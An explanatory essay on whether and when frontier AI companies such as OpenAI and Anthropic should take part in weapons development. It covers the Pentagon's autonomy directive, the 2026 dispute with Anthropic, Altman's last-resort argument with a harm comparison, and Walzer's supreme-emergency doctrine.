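# When frontier AI companies would take part in weapons development

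## What counts as weapons work for an AI company

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best-known American examples. Their models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) write text and code, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Armed forces want those abilities for many of the same reasons that hospitals and banks do. All four companies have sold to the US military. Most have also announced red lines, meaning uses they will not support whatever the customer offers, and some of these concern weapons.

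Weapons work means work that contributes directly to designing, building, aiming or controlling something meant to kill or destroy. Much military use of AI falls well outside this definition, such as when an officer at the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon, has used since September 2025) has a chatbot shorten a memo. A model that steers a missile is clearly weapons work. People disagree about the cases in between.

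### Degrees of involvement

Military uses of a model, ordered roughly from the office to the weapon, look like this:

1. Office use. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that will use AI to manage how it classifies documents, as Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported.
2. Intelligence analysis. The model sifts material that the military has already collected. The Pentagon has used Claude to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).
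3. Operational planning. The model helps staff officers work out how to carry out a mission, for instance by comparing routes for a supply convoy. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed operational planning among the things the department already did with Claude.
4. Proposing targets. The model recommends or ranks things to strike, and a person decides. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives an example of such a request: help with prioritising targets for drone strikes. The consumer version of ChatGPT turned it down.
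5. Translating a commander's orders for armed systems. An officer says "send four drones to the ridge and hold there", and the model turns the sentence into instructions that the drones' own software can execute. The model picks no target, though a mistranslation could send armed machines to the wrong ridge.
6. Controlling a weapon. The model flies an armed drone towards a vehicle after jamming has cut the radio link, say, or decides the moment of release.
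7. Designing a weapon. Amodei offered to work with the department on research to improve the reliability of the AI that would power fully autonomous weapons. By his account the department did not accept.

The list is in rough order, with each entry from office use to control bringing the model closer to the firing of a weapon. Design is harder to place because it happens years before anyone fires the weapon, but its effects are present in every shot. Anthropic's position does not follow this order, since the company refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons but offered in the same statement to help develop the technology for them.

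### Why the boundary is in dispute

Proposing targets is the hardest entry to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the broad view that the "kill chain" (the software that combines sensor data, picks out targets and settles what to hit and when) is itself a weapon system. If so, a company whose model ranks targets has supplied part of a weapon, even if none of its code runs on a drone. The narrow view is that a ranked list is advice, like a human analyst's, and that the weapon begins only after an officer has made a decision. This view is less convincing if the officer approves every target within seconds, rather than studying each one and rejecting some, because the ranking then determines what is hit.

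Intelligence analysis can become weapons work in the same way. Under Project Maven, Google had a Pentagon contract to identify and classify objects in images with machine learning. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites it as a case where a company's staff and managers fell out over defence work. Once a model has labelled an object as a truck, the label can go on a map, into a damage assessment or onto a strike list. The model's output is the same in all three cases, and the company may never learn how it was used.

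Google later tried to draw the boundary by purpose. Its AI principles, as Fortune (2024) quoted them, ruled out weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. This test works reasonably well for a warhead but badly for a general-purpose model, which has no principal purpose of that kind. It also leaves open whether ranking targets would "directly facilitate" injury. Fortune concluded that the policy left plenty of room for interpretation.

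### Fully and partially autonomous weapons

A partially autonomous weapon automates some steps, such as navigation or tracking, while a human decides on the attack. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no human taking part in the decision. Amodei uses the same terms, giving the weapons now in use in Ukraine as an example of partial autonomy and describing fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely".

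The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses slightly different terms. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a whole model of tank does not. So a missile that homes in by itself on a ship an officer has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to patrol a valley and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

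Now suppose an operator watches that drone on a screen and can call off an attack. Under the directive, the drone is still autonomous, but "operator-supervised." It is much less clear whether it is *fully* autonomous in Amodei's sense, because the operator decides nothing unless they use their veto. A company and a military customer could therefore sign the same sentence about autonomous weapons but understand it to cover different weapons.

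Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, told the Future of Life Institute that nobody really knows what "select" means in the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, and asked whether it meant "detect". If a programmer writes the description of the target and the weapon only finds things that match, one can argue that a human did the selecting, which would exclude a great many autonomous weapons from the definition. If finding a match counts as selecting, the definition is very wide, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes that it includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. In July 2026, Tan still wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means.

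### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a known area for a limited time, understanding what it will attack there, may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

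Much of the rest concerns testing. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the whole system in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or return to the operator for more input. Later changes require further tests to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features.

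An autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The reviewers have to confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon's legality.

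Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The exemptions also cover operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on such waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a provision titled "Notification of waivers".

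The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon. When the revised version came out, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive binds the department and not its suppliers, so an AI company can set stricter limits than the Pentagon's or none at all. It also applies only to weapon systems. On a plain reading, a model that an analyst consults needs no senior review, even if the analyst then adds an entry to a target list. Under the CSIS proposal to treat the kill chain as a weapon, such a model would need that review.

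The text can also change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the danger if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. The January 2023 version was in force when Anthropic and the department fell out in February 2026.

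### How a general-purpose model reaches the military

The military gets ChatGPT and Claude through contracts for access and adaptation, though the companies did not train them as military products. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the most important of these contracts on July 14, 2025. The department can spend up to $200 million on each of the four awards, which went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announced purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows" across a variety of mission areas. In these workflows, a model carries out a sequence of tasks largely on its own.

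The contracts were not public until The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to the contract language quoted in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the companies would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". That range could cover nearly every degree of involvement, although Amodei maintains that Anthropic's contracts never included fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks are based on these prototypes.

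The records describe a closer relationship than a software sale. All four agreements provide for the company and the department to exchange information. According to an AI Now Institute extract from the same article, the companies also agreed to forecast the risks that their future models might bring, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow whom Biddle interviewed, took the terms to mean that engineers were working in lockstep with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The stated purposes are compatible with that reading but don't establish it, because "warfighting" is a very loose description of a task and the redactions hide much of the detail that would settle the matter.

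Some soldiers and civilian staff then use the models through a chatbot in an Army workspace that runs on software called Ask Sage. Others use models built into data platforms they already work with, such as Advana or the Maven Smart System. The department also has an internal portal, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million of its personnel had adopted by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

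Getting a model onto classified networks is a separate step. Claude was the first of the four companies' models to get there, through a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company that already had approval for classified operations. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was still the only one there in mid-February 2026. By then, US forces had used it in the raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. A company may also adapt its model for these customers. Anthropic has supplied custom versions, and an update to OpenAI's contract has a heading for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", with everything beneath it blacked out.

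The same general-purpose model can be used to draft a memo or a target list. Its purpose depends on each request, whereas a missile's is obvious from the product. This is why companies write their red lines as lists of forbidden uses, and why the Pentagon objected to a supplier having such a list at all.

### The dispute of 2026

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to require new terms from its AI vendors, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Amodei described the demand as "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26, keeping its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The next day Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar it from defence contracts. OpenAI signed an agreement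 for classified networks that day, according to The Intercept, and announced it on February 28. The department formally notified Anthropic of the designation on March 4, and the company filed two legal challenges under different statutes on March 9, according to the chronology in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. News of a classified deal with Google came in the last week of April. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with six more companies, including OpenAI and xAI's parent SpaceX, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). A federal judge overturned the designation in late August, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department in the challenge under the other statute. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court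 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

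## The case for weapons work only when every alternative is worse

On April 10, 2025, ten months before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not rule out helping the Pentagon develop a weapons platform when asked about building weapons. "I will never say never, because the world could get really weird," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Rule Out Helping Pentagon on AI Weapons* (2025). He was speaking by video at a Vanderbilt University conference on modern conflict with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who directed the university's Institute of National Security and also sat on OpenAI's board, according to the university's *Sam Altman to open Vanderbilt Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats* (2025).

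Bloomberg Law reported that Altman did not expect to do weapons work "in the foreseeable future" unless it was a trade-off among really bad options. That condition is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is hard to know how strictly Altman put it. Investing.com's *Altman on AGI* (2025) quotes a firmer version, "we would not do that", followed by a reason: "I don't think most of the world wants AI making weapons decisions." The university's own account, *Sam Altman on future AI* (2025), omits the exchange. It quotes Altman saying "We don't get to opt out of this", but he was talking about the advance of AI in general.

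Altman's remarks outline the constrained-scenarios argument that a company should normally not help build weapons but may do so in narrow circumstances where every alternative is worse. He did not explain which options would count as really bad, who would judge them, or what OpenAI would then be willing to build.

### Altman's position in February 2026

Altman returned to the subject on February 26, 2026, in a memo to staff about Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, which Axios obtained (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*). He wrote that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill autonomously, and that important automated decisions should keep a human "in the loop". The memo also described the deal he wanted, a contract for classified networks that would allow any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such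 as domestic surveillance and "autonomous offensive weapons".

The memo reverses the default that Altman described at Vanderbilt in 2025, which was to refuse weapons work, with a possible exception if the situation was bad enough. The memo allows weapons work apart from a short list of exclusions, and it doesn't lift those exclusions in an emergency. For example, helping to build a drone that tracks a vehicle by itself while a soldier decides whether to fire would have needed Altman's exception, but the memo allows it if the model runs in a data centre. The exclusion of autonomous weapons covers only "offensive" ones, so the memo also leaves room for those that only defend, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

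On February 27, Altman told CNBC that AI companies should help the armed forces, as long as the forces obey the law and respect a few red lines the companies share (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon the same day, hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Altman's announcement listed "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems" among the company's main safety principles (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models*). This is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander can be responsible for a drone that chooses its own targets while nobody is watching.

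Altman explained the deal the next day in a question session on X, which Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces at length. OpenAI had long planned to do only non-classified work. But Altman argued that the industry keeps telling the Pentagon that AI will decide geopolitical conflicts and that "China is rushing ahead", and then declines to help. He also promised that OpenAI would switch its tool off if the Pentagon broke the rules, but not because OpenAI disagreed with "a particular (legal military) decision".

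That promise is hard to reconcile with the Vanderbilt answer. A company that takes part only in the worst circumstances has to judge when circumstances are that bad, and here Altman declined to judge individual operations. The two are consistent only if OpenAI makes its judgment once, before it signs, and then accepts what follows.

OpenAI's written policy has since moved further from treating weapons work as a last resort. On July 8, OpenAI announced principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that also cover its existing Pentagon work. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the targeting process get heightened scrutiny. The principles require appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Decisions on particular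 projects will build up into a body of "case law". The policy does not limit weapons work to emergencies, so OpenAI's published rules no longer depend on the constrained-scenarios argument, though that argument may still be right.

### The argument in four premises

Altman never set the argument out in steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Weapons work is normally wrong, or at least unwise, for a frontier AI company.
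2. An emergency could make abstaining worse than taking part.
3. A careful builder does less harm than a careless one.
4. The company can keep the exception narrow.

If all four hold, the company should refuse in ordinary times and take part when an emergency leaves nothing better.

The first premise needs a reason that applies to AI companies in particular. Few people think that every maker of rifles or radar acts wrongly, since states need arms to defend themselves. One possible reason is that current models make too many mistakes. Another is that no machine should decide to kill. Altman's remark about what most of the world wants suggests a third, the lack of public consent. The choice of reason matters because an emergency affects each one differently. An emergency does not make a model more accurate, though it may make errors more tolerable, and it could well change what the public will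 accept. Some people reject the premise. *OpenAI #13*, a commentary from April 2025, predicts that OpenAI will help the Pentagon with AI weapons and says this is not a bad thing, because the risk lies "in developing highly capable AIs in the first place". On that view there is no presumption against weapons work to override, and the company can do it without an emergency.

Even when the danger is terrible, the second premise holds only if the company's help would reduce it in time. Suppose an ally faces swarms of attack drones that arrive faster than human gunners can assign interceptors to them, and only a frontier model can assign them fast enough. If the company abstains, more people will die. If the ally's existing software can do the job, the danger is the same, but the company has no reason to take part. Something milder may also work, such as helping to find the launch sites or securing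 the ally's networks against attack.

Altman relied on the third premise in March 2026, at a staff meeting about the Pentagon deal. He said there would be "at least one other actor, which I assume will be xAI", willing to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). This supports taking part only if OpenAI is more careful than xAI and its safeguards stay in place in the system it delivers. Altman hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". A safety stack is the set of filters, classifiers and trained refusals that a company runs around its model.

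The Intercept found in contract records that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If a company's main safeguard is that its model refuses some requests, a customer that negotiates the refusals away gets roughly what a careless rival would have sold it. The benefits of careful testing last longer. If a company finds that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers and fixes the fault before delivery, it has reduced the harm whatever the customer later asks for.

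Every company can also believe that it is the careful one, though they cannot all be right. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* reports critics' worry that this reasoning contributes to a race among AI companies to loosen their limits. When one company takes on weapons work to keep out someone worse, the next can treat that decision as evidence that somebody will always build the weapons.

Finally, to keep the exception narrow, a company needs a trigger that outsiders can recognise and a way to stop. "The world could get really weird" is too vague to be a trigger. Stopping is harder for weapons than for most emergency measures, such as curfews, because a weapon stays in the arsenal after the danger has passed, and the next user may have a much less pressing reason to fire it.

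### Comparing the harms

The comparison at the centre of the argument fits in one line. Let A be the expected harm if the company takes part, B the harm if a less careful builder does the work instead, and N the harm if nobody builds the weapon. Let p be the chance that another builder steps in when the company abstains. C is the cost of the precedent, meaning the harm from later and less justified weapons work that this exception encourages. Taking part is better when

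A + C < pB + (1 − p)N

The left side of the inequality is the harm from joining, and the right side is the expected harm from staying out, which leads to either the careless builder's weapon or no weapon at all. If B is larger than N, the inequality rearranges to p > (A + C − N) / (B − N), so the company should join when p, the chance of replacement, is above that threshold.

All the numbers here are invented. Let A = 40, B = 70 and N = 20, and ignore the precedent for now. With no emergency, the best outcome is that nobody builds, and the worst is that the careless builder does. Staying out has an expected harm of 70p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 50p, which exceeds 40 when p is above 0.4. So the company should join if it thinks the chance of a replacement is above 40%, and otherwise stay out. The table varies the inputs.

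| Invented case | A | B | N | C | Taking part is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency, no precedent cost | 40 | 70 | 20 | 0 | p is above 0.4 |
| No emergency, with a precedent cost | 40 | 70 | 20 | 15 | p is above 0.7 |
| The rival is nearly as careful | 40 | 50 | 20 | 15 | never |
| Emergency | 40 | 70 | 60 | 15 | always |

In the emergency, having no weapon is itself a disaster. The harm from joining is 55, including the harm from the precedent, while the harm from staying out is between 60 and 70 whatever the rival does, so the company no longer needs to guess p.

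The formula also shows that the argument contains two different cases for taking part. N is weighted by the chance that nobody else builds, so raising it from 20 to 60 adds only 4 points to the harm of staying out if a replacement is 90% likely, but 36 points if a replacement is 10% likely. An emergency is therefore a strong reason to take part for a company that few others could replace. When rivals are ready to step in, the emergency matters little, and the case for joining depends on the company being more careful than they are.

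Altman's Vanderbilt answer is about an emergency, but the remark about xAI is about a rival and would apply equally well in peacetime. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants weapons work to stay exceptional, because if p is above 0.7 in peacetime, then by the second row of the table, the company should take part in peacetime too. People who want weapons work to be a last resort have to argue either that refusals usually do change what gets built, or that C is large. With the first row's other numbers, a C of 30 or more would rule out taking part without an emergency, even if a replacement were certain.

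C might also be negative. Altman said in the session on X that OpenAI had negotiated for similar terms to be offered to every other AI lab. OpenAI's joining lowers the harm from later deals if those terms are stricter than what the other labs would have signed, but raises it if they are looser than what Anthropic was holding out for.

The formula makes three questionable assumptions. The first is that the careful builder takes the careless one's place, but a military can buy from both, and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI signed. If there is an even chance that the careless system does the work anyway after the careful company joins, A rises from 40 to 55, halfway to B. The threshold then rises from 0.4 to 0.7, even without counting the precedent.

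The formula also compares taking part only with staying out, but weapons work is a last resort only if it is better than every alternative. In the emergency row, if supplying early-warning software instead would lead to an expected harm of 50, the company should supply the software, even though building the weapon would still be better than doing nothing.

The formula also puts everything on one scale. Someone who thinks a company answers differently for deaths it helps cause than for deaths it fails to prevent will not accept that 40 is better than 60 just because it is smaller. Even someone who does accept this will have trouble estimating N, the harm from a war that may never happen and that the weapon may or may not have prevented.

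### Walzer's supreme emergency

Just war theory has long debated an exception with the same structure. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer hesitantly concluded that a state on the brink of defeat may, in what he called a supreme emergency, break the rule against deliberately attacking civilians. The central example is Britain's bombing of German cities. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, connects the idea with the claim that Britain's position in 1940 made the bombing necessary, and credits Walzer with developing the idea into a full doctrine.

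Walzer held that a state must meet two tests. The danger must be imminent, leaving no time for other means to work, and it must be grave, "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Ordinary defeat is not grave enough, since countries survive losing wars and provinces. Walzer thought a Nazi victory met this test because it threatened to destroy or enslave whole peoples.

The imminence test limits the exception in time. In 1940 and 1941 Britain had few allies and hardly any way to strike Germany except by bomber. Once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too, a German victory was no longer imminent, and on Walzer's account the excuse had lapsed. The bombing went on until 1945, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency was over. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's exemption against its critics as "tightly cabined". The exemption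 is narrow as written, but the bombing it was meant to excuse outlasted its justification by about three years.

An AI company can apply the gravity test fairly easily. A threatened genocide or the conquest of a democracy would pass, but a lost contract or a rival's lead on a benchmark would not. The imminence test is harder to apply because designing a weapon takes years. Britain's bombers already existed in 1940, so the decision was about how to use them. A company that waits to design a weapon until the danger is imminent may finish too late to help, but starting earlier means starting before the exception applies. The test suits tasks that a finished model can take on within days, such as translating a commander's orders into instructions for drones. Peacetime preparation is itself weapons work, even if the company plans to deploy only in an emergency, as a defender of the exception could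 propose. Once the weapon exists, holding it back until an emergency depends on the customer's willingness to wait.

The comparison is unfair to the company in one respect. Walzer's exception permits what would otherwise be murder, but most weapons work isn't murder, and a missile that defends a city doesn't need a supreme emergency to justify it. A company could therefore reasonably accept a lower bar than Walzer's, but it would have to explain where that bar is, which "really bad options" doesn't specify.

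Walzer limits supreme emergency to the intentional killing of innocent people. But Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that a supreme emergency also exists when there are moral reasons to act in a way that will foreseeably kill innocent people, even if no one intends their deaths. A company whose model ranks targets over a long campaign can foresee that some of the dead will be bystanders, even if every officer involved tries to spare them. If Neu is right, much of what companies regard as routine military support needs the kind of justification that Altman reserved for a very weird world.

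Others think AI companies should refuse weapons work whatever the circumstances. Just war theorists are divided in the same way over civilians' immunity. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, describes some who hold that nothing can override that immunity and others, like Walzer, who would override it only in the most extreme circumstances.

### Who declares the emergency

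The main objection to Walzer's doctrine is that those who decide to break the rule also declare the emergency, so how strictly the two tests are applied depends on them. A cabinet that wants to bomb cities is badly placed to judge whether it has run out of other choices, because it is frightened and short of time and will have to defend the decision afterwards.

The problem gets worse once everybody may use the exception. *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense* (2009), a thesis from Texas A&M University, argues that Walzer's reasoning is broad enough for terrorist groups to adopt, although Walzer wants to exclude them. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that a country's enemies could invoke it too. An American AI developer, for example, could cite China's progress as its emergency,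 and a Chinese developer could then cite the American company's decision as its own emergency. Each would raise the other's estimate of p, and both would end up building a weapon they otherwise would not have built.

A company also has commercial interests that a cabinet does not, and it can sincerely believe that a situation is desperate when that belief also benefits it. The fee probably explains little about OpenAI's February deal, which the company valued at a few million dollars, against revenue of more than $20 billion. Market position may have mattered more, since Axios pointed out before the signing that such a deal could lead to OpenAI replacing Anthropic on classified networks.

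OpenAI's defence of its Pentagon deal shows how easily the argument that the alternatives were worse can be applied to lesser emergencies. Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed", but said it was meant to calm a situation that was dangerous for Anthropic, for competition and for the country. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, adds the fear that the government might nationalise an AI lab. These may have been good reasons to sign, but the emergency was a contract dispute between a ministry and a software supplier, which came nowhere near meeting either of Walzer's tests. Within about two days, the dispute had helped move OpenAI from non-classified work onto classified networks.

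Someone other than the company could declare the emergency, but it is hard to find anyone independent to do it. The Pentagon is a poor choice because it is the customer, and OpenAI's own reviewers work inside the company. Caroline Zier, who has led OpenAI's work on limits for military AI since November 2026, is a "Pentagon hand", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her Pentagon experience should help her spot a bad request, but it does not make her judgment independent. OpenAI has promised not to make anyone support Department of War projects against their will, so an engineer can decline to work on a weapon but cannot stop the company from building it.

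OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) announced help for the public bodies that oversee how governments use AI. Better-equipped overseers might catch a government that exaggerates a threat, but they would still have no say over when OpenAI suspends its own rules. A vote in Congress would be more independent of both buyer and seller, but a company that waits for one largely leaves the decision to elected government, which is a different position from doing weapons work only as a last resort.

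A company could also commit in advance by publishing the conditions under which it would do weapons work, such as an armed attack on a treaty ally together with an outside panel's finding that no existing system can meet it. This would make it much easier to spot a company claiming, out of self-interest, that every alternative is worse. But Altman refused to say never because the world might change in ways nobody could foresee, and a published list is most likely to miss those cases.

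## The case for waiting until the systems are reliable and supervised

Anthropic's exception depends on the state of the technology, unlike Altman's, which depends on the state of the world. In his statement of February 26, 2026, Amodei called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He still refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, saying that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" and that nobody has built the oversight such weapons would need.

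The reliability objection is that a weapon that misreads a scene can kill soldiers or civilians. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that puts "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". The oversight objection is that taking humans out of the decision also removes their judgment. A soldier ordered to fire on a truck may notice children in the back and hold fire. When no human takes part, something else has to notice them. Amodei wrote that the "proper guardrails" don't exist today, but he did not describe them.

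The offer of joint research follows from the first objection. If unreliability is the obstacle, Anthropic can help remove it. But such research is weapons work, because it helps design the weapon. Amodei did not say who would run the research or what result would complete it.

### A refusal that can expire

Imagining a machine that works perfectly helps distinguish a conditional red line from a moral one. Someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill would refuse to build a drone that did so, even if it never mistook a farmer for a fighter and had well-designed oversight. The reasons Amodei gave would leave Anthropic with no objection to building that drone, which makes its red line conditional.

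Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance does not end once the systems are reliable and supervised. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and better models make it worse, because they can assemble scattered records of someone's movements and web browsing into a picture of their whole life. He thinks it is legal only where the law has not caught up with AI, so a better law would forbid it, whereas better rules for autonomous weapons would be a step towards permitting them.

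The division is less clear in the court papers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic also had a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company told the court that giving up its usage limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which sounds like a moral objection to the weapons too. But the value could equally be not selling things that don't work safely, which would permit the sale once they do. Anthropic also told the court that its usage policy bars uses for which Claude "is not ready", which fits the second reading better.

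### Where democracies should stop

Amodei had argued more broadly in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as The Decoder quotes him. He named four technologies that an autocracy could use against its own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda personalised over years, and AI that advises on strategy.

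He did not want all four treated the same way. The Decoder reported that he considered autonomous weapons and strategic AI more complicated, and that his main concern was that there would be too few "fingers on the button". A general who wants to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers to go along, and some may refuse, but a general with a drone army needs only the few people who operate it.

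This worry differs from the one about reliability. Making a drone army more reliable reduces the danger that it will misfire and harm people nearby, but also makes it more useful for a coup. Oversight therefore has to catch the drones' mistakes and also stop people from misusing drones that work correctly. The February statement deals mainly with mistakes. If Anthropic dropped its refusal as soon as the models became accurate, it would be ignoring the concern that Amodei had put first a month earlier.

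In June 2026 Amodei suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a ban would still apply after the weapons improved. He now seems to think that a democracy may one day use them against foreign enemies but should not be free to use them at home.

### The terms in the emails

The negotiation began in the autumn of 2025 over a plan to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the military use the model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about those two by email and exchanged draft contract language. The emails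 became public on June 30, 2026, in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, credits the Wall Street Journal with reporting them first.

Amodei presented his terms as technical advice. In a January 15 email, he wrote that the terms came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. He added that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the department switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

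Michael called Amodei's position "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). Amodei had tried to treat defensive weapons differently from offensive ones, but Michael ruled out that possible compromise, answering that "there is no distinction in our world" between the two. Altman's February memo relied on the same distinction.

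Late in February the department sent wording that, in Amodei's view, would "completely remove our redlines". Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation the next day, but the two sides kept negotiating. On March 4, a day after Hegseth had formally made the designation, Michael wrote that "we are very close here". He still required only one change, to a phrase in the clause on bulk data collection. If his email is accurate, surveillance was by then a bigger obstacle than weapons.

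### Whether the refusal hampers the military

Michael complained publicly that Anthropic's conditions amounted to a ban on ordinary military work. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had inherited 25 pages of prohibited uses, including planning missile and bomb strikes. He then spent three months presenting scenarios to Anthropic to seek case-by-case exceptions, in which the company permits an otherwise barred use after judging the particular customer and task.

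Michael said Anthropic granted an exception for a scenario in which hundreds of drones descend at night on a sleeping base and only a laser directed by AI can respond in time. In another scenario, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to act. Michael said the company replied "maybe that's an exception" but wanted a phone call each time. Anthropic called this "patently false". Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, had already reported in February that Amodei's answer to the missile question outraged Michael.

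Michael later swore that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call the company in real time for exceptions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any veto over lawful operational decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond its usage policy. That finding counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to supervise battles, though it doesn't settle what anyone said about missiles in December.

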